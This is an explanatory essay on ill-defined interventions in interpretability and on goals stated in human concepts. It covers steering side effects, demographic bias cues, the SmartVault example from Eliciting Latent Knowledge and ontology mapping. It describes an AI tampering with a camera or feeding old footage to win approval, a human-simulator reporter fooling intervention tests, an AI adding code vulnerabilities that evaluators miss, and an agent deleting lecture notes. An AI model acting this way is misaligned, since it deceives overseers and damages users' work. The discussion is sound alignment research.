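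Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a related problem in 2023. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0. Copying both from a source (1, 0) to a base (−1, 0) leaves the output unchanged. But copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns the base into (0, 1), which changes the output because the second activation is now 1. The diagonal therefore seems to carry the concept. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by Makelov, Lange and Nanda's definition. In the two-activation example, however, the intervention is clearly faulty, since no input makes the second activation 1.

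### Side effects of steering

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They used 67 behaviours with ordinary names, such as thoroughness, and three language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 4 for each behaviour. Depending on the model, steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs tested. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

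Other human concepts therefore often change along with the intended one. But Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour in only one way, so their experiment can't show that an intervention is ill-defined. In one of the models, steering towards thoroughness made the answers disclose more uncertainty. If every way of making answers more thorough increased disclosure equally, the increase would be an effect of thoroughness. Testing this would require comparing steering with another method, such as asking for thorough answers.

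*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) makes such a comparison for several styles in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Steering the models towards emotional or creative answers made those answers much less coherent and greatly lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A combined approach brought the smaller model's accuracy back to 50.6 per cent for the emotional style, still far below its accuracy when the researchers asked for the style in the prompt. The paper attributes the loss mainly to the way steering changes activations, not to the styles themselves. Although coherence is a human concept, losing it along with accuracy suggests that steering damaged the network, more than that the researchers overlooked a choice between two kinds of emotional answer.

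The difference between methods can be smaller. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) compares prompting and steering as ways of restoring traits that weaken when someone asks a model for a particular style. In the test with concise answers, conciseness scored 0.48 after prompting and 0.37 after steering. If the map includes conciseness, the result of restoring the other trait therefore depends on the method. The paper suggests that steering may disturb the activations behind the original style, which would again be a fault in the intervention.

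### Signalling a user's race or gender

Text edits provide the best evidence for unmapped human concepts. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask three language models for medical, legal and salary advice in cases where the user's race and gender should make no difference. They signalled race through a first name, African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement.

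The choice of signal often determined which group seemed to receive more favourable answers. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two signals of race gave clear differences in opposite directions. For example, some signals made GPT-5.2's legal advice more favourable to Black users and others made it less so.

The signals also changed how difficult the text was to read, which Tonneau and colleagues measured with a standard formula that estimates the school grade needed to understand a text. The type of signal accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in grade level, and grade level helped to predict the answers in all nine combinations. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, each additional grade was associated with a recommendation about $254 lower, after adjusting for the race signalled, the race the model inferred and the question.

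A map containing only race and advice leaves out reading difficulty, which is also a human concept. Dialect provides further evidence that such concepts matter. OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from dialect when asked, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of either of the other two models. The wording must have affected the advice in some way other than through the model's answer about race.

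This evidence is still weaker than that from the heated room. Nobody rewrote the prompts to hold the reading level fixed, so the formula may be measuring some other feature of the language. First names can also suggest a person's social class, which the study did not measure.

Some of the signals may also have failed to set race. When researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to infer the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.4 per cent of the explicit statements about Black users, but for only 4.7 to 11.2 per cent of the names, depending on the list, and for less than 2 per cent of the earlier conversations. If these answers reflect what the model uses when giving advice, a name often fails to convey that the user is Black.

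Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a similar disagreement with seven models and six ways of signalling age, gender or race. Results under different signals correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 but led to different conclusions about bias. Names in the system prompt, which contains general instructions to the model, produced significant differences between groups in 1 of 24 tests, while explicit statements in the user's message did so in 20 of them. Weeber and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model may treat such a statement as a request for a personalised answer. Whether the user wants one would then be an unmapped human concept.

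Differences can also arise from wording alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1 per cent of the time. They call the effect of such an edit ill-defined, as epidemiologists do for treatments with several versions, because changing the gender in a text also changes its words.

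To check that their edits changed the patient's gender, Yang and colleagues asked two Llama models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 96 per cent for the larger one, so the edit usually set the concept, at least in those models. The similar effect of paraphrasing therefore suggests sensitivity to wording that has no human name.

The comparison does not prove this, because a paraphrase can also change human concepts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a small change of wording in a medical case can make the patient seem less reliable or shift the emphasis to a different symptom. Some effects of gender also remain after the comparison. Changing biographies from male to female lowered the odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" rather than "nurse" by about 40 per cent, and paraphrasing did not explain the drop.

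*RATE* (2024) offers another check for models that score the quality of answers. A language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and then rewrites it again to change that attribute back. If the scores don't return to their original distribution, the rewriting has also altered something else, such as grammar or tone. Researchers have to measure these other attributes separately to find out which ones changed.

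## What ill-defined interventions mean for goals stated in human concepts

Researchers who intervene on a network choose how to set a concept. When a person gives an AI a goal, the AI makes that choice. The argument that ill-defined interventions make this risky has four premises:

1. People state goals and predict results in their own concepts. Someone asks for a warm room and expects, from experience with heat pumps, that the occupants will be well with probability 0.9.
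2. The map between those concepts and the AI's model covers only some of them. Here it leaves out the air.
3. The request has several implementations, which have different results because they differ in an unmapped variable.
4. The AI chooses among the implementations by criteria of its own, such as cost.

The AI can therefore carry out the request without producing the result the person predicted. If the burner is the cheapest appliance, a cost-minimising system will use it to warm the room as asked, and the occupants will be well with probability 0.

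The second premise is easy to accept. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) considers systems that translate documents into the variables of a formal model, for instance to decide who is eligible for benefits. It warns that some concepts central to an institution may be hard to translate, because they are matters of degree or because no yes-or-no variable captures their normative meaning. The model can then produce systematically wrong conclusions even if its structure is sound. The fourth premise is more doubtful, since an AI doesn't have to choose by cost.

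### Choosing by outcomes

Let U be a *utility function*, which gives each human-level state a number that is higher the more the person wants that state. For each allowed intervention i, the AI can predict the resulting AI-level states, translate them with τ and calculate

value(i) = the average of U(τ(x)) over states x with distribution P_i.

The AI then carries out the intervention with the highest value. If U is 1 when the occupants are well and 0 otherwise, the heat pump has a value of 0.9, the heat pump with ventilation has a value of 1, and the burner has a value of 0. The AI picks the heat pump with ventilation, and the person gets a better result than they predicted.

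This calculation uses neither the intervention map nor the human-level model, so it doesn't matter whether do(T = warm) is ill-defined. The map doesn't need to include the air either, because the AI's own model already includes the effect of foul air on people. The calculation can also include costs. If healthy occupants are worth 100 and the three appliances cost 3, 4 and 1, the appliances' values are 87, 96 and −1, and the AI still picks ventilation.

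The objection is strong because an ambiguous intervention doesn't make a goal ambiguous if the goal depends only on mapped variables and τ is correct.

### Where choosing by outcomes fails

People often name an action and leave the outcome unsaid. If the AI treats "make the room warm" as its whole goal, all three appliances have value 1, and the AI chooses among them by cost. The person could add the occupants' health to the goal, but would then have to think of everything else that heating might affect. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. The incident shows how much an instruction can leave unsaid, but it is weak evidence about how an AI chooses among implementations, because the agent attributed the deletion to its own carelessness.

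A person may also approve a plan by reading its steps in human terms. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes how a coarse model of an agent's actions can be a *sound abstraction* of a detailed one. If the coarse model implies that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves some condition, then the detailed model implies that at least one way of carrying out the sequence achieves it. If the action is "warm the room" and the condition is "the occupants are well", the heat pump with ventilation satisfies this guarantee, even if the AI then uses the burner. The guarantee is useful only if whoever chooses the details also wants the condition to hold. A person reviewing a plan should therefore see the translated results of the implementation the AI intends to use, not just its human-level name.

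Even translated results are not enough if the person cares about the unmapped variable itself. Suppose the person wants clean air for its own sake, and the AI can combine the burner with the pill that keeps people well whatever they breathe. The room is then warm and the occupants well, as with the ventilated heat pump. τ maps both outcomes to the same human-level state, so every utility function on T and W gives them the same value. Without the pill, a goal of healthy occupants would have protected the air indirectly.

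The calculation also depends on τ being correct, and researchers may have used agreement under intervention to show that it is. An ill-defined intervention undermines this evidence. In the heated room, τ is exactly right but fails the test if researchers try all three appliances. They might respond by allowing more complicated maps, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex maps achieve near-perfect agreement even for networks that cannot do the task the human-level model describes.

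A map can pass a consistency check even with its concepts reversed. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example with "English" concepts for zero and one and "Latin" concepts for the same digits. Translating and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then translating, although each Latin concept means the opposite of its English counterpart. An AI that used this translation would give zeros to a person who wanted ones. The paper concludes that when several sound translations exist, a further step has to select the one that matches what people mean.

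### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* uses the SmartVault, a building whose AI protects a diamond, to illustrate the problem of learning what an AI knows. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted picture looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

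A small model shows how this resembles the heated room. X_D says whether the diamond is present, X_K whether the camera is working or someone has tampered with it, and X_V what the picture shows:

- X_V = diamond if X_K = tampered
- otherwise X_V = diamond exactly when X_D = present

Suppose the map includes the diamond and the picture but not the state of the camera. In the person's model, the picture shows a diamond exactly when there is one. "Remove the diamond" is ill-defined, because the picture afterwards shows an empty pedestal if the camera works and a diamond if it doesn't. Under the labelling rule for strong abstraction, tampering with the camera counts as doing nothing.

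Now suppose the AI is comparing three plans:

| Plan | Probability that the diamond stays | Probability that the picture shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lock the door and post a guard | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Feed old footage to the screen | 0.5 | 1 |

If the AI chooses by the predicted picture, it picks the old footage. A person who approves this plan from that picture feels certain that the diamond will stay, but the probability is only 0.5. If the AI instead translates its own prediction about the diamond, it picks the guard. The AI doesn't need a human concept for the state of the camera to do this, so choosing by outcomes works here as it did for the occupants' health.

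The owner may still want the camera to keep working, to check on the diamond next week. A plan that posts a guard and disconnects the camera would score just as well as a plan that only posts a guard. The AI could distinguish the two plans only if the map included the camera.

The camera also matters for checking whether the map is correct. Christiano and colleagues call the part of the AI that answers people's questions the *reporter*, and it plays the role of τ. They want it to be a *direct translator*, which uses the AI's own variables to work out where the diamond is. But training might produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the picture. If people provide training answers only in cases they fully understand, the two give the same answers throughout training, but they differ when the AI tampers with the camera in a way nobody can detect.

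According to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, it would be enough for people to ask whether the video shows what is actually happening and to reject any plan for which the honest answer is no, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked. This adds one yes-or-no concept to the map, but that concept has to cover many cases. The data might not come from the camera, the light sensors might fail, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. If the AI is protecting people, the figures on the screen might be machines or actors. The proposal is for the reporter to distinguish the normal explanation of the picture from all the others, without having to describe the others. The map then doesn't need a separate variable for each kind of deception, but it does need to represent how a normal picture is produced.

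Abram Demski proposed using interventions to tell the two kinds of reporter apart, in a submission that the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* summarise. The tester chooses an answer, such as "the diamond is gone", and makes the smallest change to the AI's internal state that makes the reporter give that answer. The tester then recomputes everything that depends on the change and asks the reporter other questions, and a person judges whether the answers are plausible.

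A partial map can make this test reject a direct translator. If the smallest change that removes the diamond also disables the camera, the reporter will correctly answer that the diamond is gone and that the picture shows a diamond. These answers look contradictory to someone who can't ask about the camera.

The test can also accept a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter of this kind that monitors one part of the AI's internal state. If someone alters that part, the reporter treats the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and answers as a person would if that were true. Altering the monitored part may be the smallest change that produces the chosen answer, in which case the reporter passes every test without translating anything.

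### Carrying a utility function across a map

Calculating value(i) converts a utility function on human-level states into one on AI-level states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this step for an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. The agent's goal is a utility function U on states of the old model, so de Blanc looks for a function φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state x the utility U(φ(x)). If φ returns several old states with different probabilities, the agent uses their expected utility.

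To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a function in the opposite direction. Translating a state from either model into the other, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back should give nearly the same prediction as the original model. A computer search adjusts both functions to minimize the differences between these predictions.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. The search matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The new middle position corresponds to each of the two old inner positions with probability of about one half. Only the right end has utility 1 in the new model, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand in the second position of the old corridor, the new middle position would have had a utility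 of about 0.5.

This method assumes full coverage, because φ returns complete states of the old model and the utility function depends on nothing else. It also assumes that the agent has the same actions and sensors in both models. The three appliances would therefore be three actions in both models, and the old model would have to predict the result of each, but a person whose model contains only "warm the room" doesn't have those predictions.

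*REPL's and ELK*, a forum post, similarly proposes training a map F from an AI's states to a person's, so that translating the AI's prediction gives the same result as having the person predict from the translated starting state. A commenter objected that this assumes we already know how to find "the state according to the AI/human". Another pointed out that the person, or a model of the person, would need a description of the full state to predict from it. If that description leaves out air quality, the person's model makes one prediction for a warm room, but the AI makes one for clean air and another for foul air, so no F can make them all match.

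*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) states the coverage assumption exactly and shows how to weaken it. It represents what a person cares about as a list of features, each with a value, and scores the AI's behaviour by adding up the values of the features that behaviour has. People sometimes miss features, so they rate the behaviour they believe they saw. The task is to recover the values from these ratings.

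In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5. The evaluator gives the vulnerable piece a 2 instead of the −3 it deserves. Because the evaluator didn't notice a vulnerability in any of the four pieces, the ratings are compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, including +5. An AI trained on these ratings might add vulnerabilities on purpose. If the evaluator also rates a fifth piece and notices its vulnerability, they give it −3, which shows that a vulnerability is worth −5. This works even if the evaluator never corrects the earlier mistake, but it requires knowing what the evaluator believed about each piece.

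We usually don't know exactly which features a person uses. Lang and Forré prove that an AI's features can replace the person's if a linear translation (one that uses only weighted sums) recovers every human feature from the AI's features and also reproduces the person's beliefs about what they observed. If ratings of the observed cases also determine the scores of all other cases, we can learn the utility function directly on the AI's features. The translation has to exist, but nobody needs to write it down. In the heated room example, an AI could therefore learn to avoid foul air even though no explicit map contains the air, as long as the people who rate rooms sometimes notice it.

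The AI's features must also reproduce the person's mistakes. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model, but call this the most speculative part of their proposal.

A guarantee that a full translation exists would help, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem provides one only for some concepts. The theorem also assumes agreement about observations, which doesn't ensure agreement about the results of interventions.

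### Worst cases, questions and defaults

If an instruction remains ambiguous, a planner can judge it by its worst implementation. The planner can represent such an instruction as an abstract action. Haddawy and Doan (2013), in *Abstracting Probabilistic Actions*, group similar actions into one abstract action so that a planner has fewer plans to compare. In *Theoretical Foundations for Abstraction-Based Probabilistic Planning* (2013), an abstract action leads to a set of probability distributions rather than one. "Warm the room" would lead to three distributions, one for each appliance.

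The burner has the worst result, since it leaves nobody well. An untouched room is better, so a planner that follows this rule leaves the heating off. That is too cautious if the planner can choose the appliance, because it could pick the best one. The rule makes more sense if the planner has to pass the instruction to someone else, such as a contractor who might install a burner. The rule doesn't help with harms outside the map, because the burner and pill together have a perfect score on health.

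Alternatively, the AI can ask which implementation the person means. It can detect the ambiguity by itself, by translating the result of each implementation and checking whether the translations differ. It can also ask in terms the map already contains: "I can warm the room in a way that leaves everyone well, or more cheaply in a way that makes everyone ill. Which do you want?" The person can answer without hearing about the air. But if the AI compares the ventilated heat pump with the burner and pill, it finds no difference in the mapped variables and has no reason to ask.

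*Constituting What Counts* proposes a division of labour that would settle some of these questions in advance. People decide which objects count, and the AI works out the processes that involve them, so its conclusions can still be judged by what people care about. This would protect the air only if people had included it among the objects that count.

A default requires less foresight. If the AI leaves alone whatever the instruction doesn't mention, it uses the plain heat pump, and the person's prediction of 0.9 is correct. But a default has the general limits of restricted lists, and the existing state of affairs may already be bad. In the SmartVault, an AI that leaves the camera alone may preserve a robber's tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* rejects the idea that whatever would happen by default is safe, since other people or AIs may have arranged it.

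It suggests comparing the result of the AI's choice with the results of other choices that look equally good to the person. Its example is an advertisement designed to make viewers devote their lives to paperclips years later. Viewers can't tell it from other advertisements, but almost none of the others would have this effect, so the result stands out. With the earlier figures for how often people use each appliance, the average probability that the occupants are well is 0.84, so the burner's probability of 0 stands out in the same way. The average is a check on the AI's choice here, so it doesn't have to predict that choice.

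Christiano and colleagues regard this as a best guess that needs much more work, and they describe a case where it would fail. Suppose people slowly lose their minds in most atmospheres other than the one they are used to. An AI that averaged over all possible atmospheres would then conclude that losing one's mind was the normal result. To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues would have the AI give more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to.
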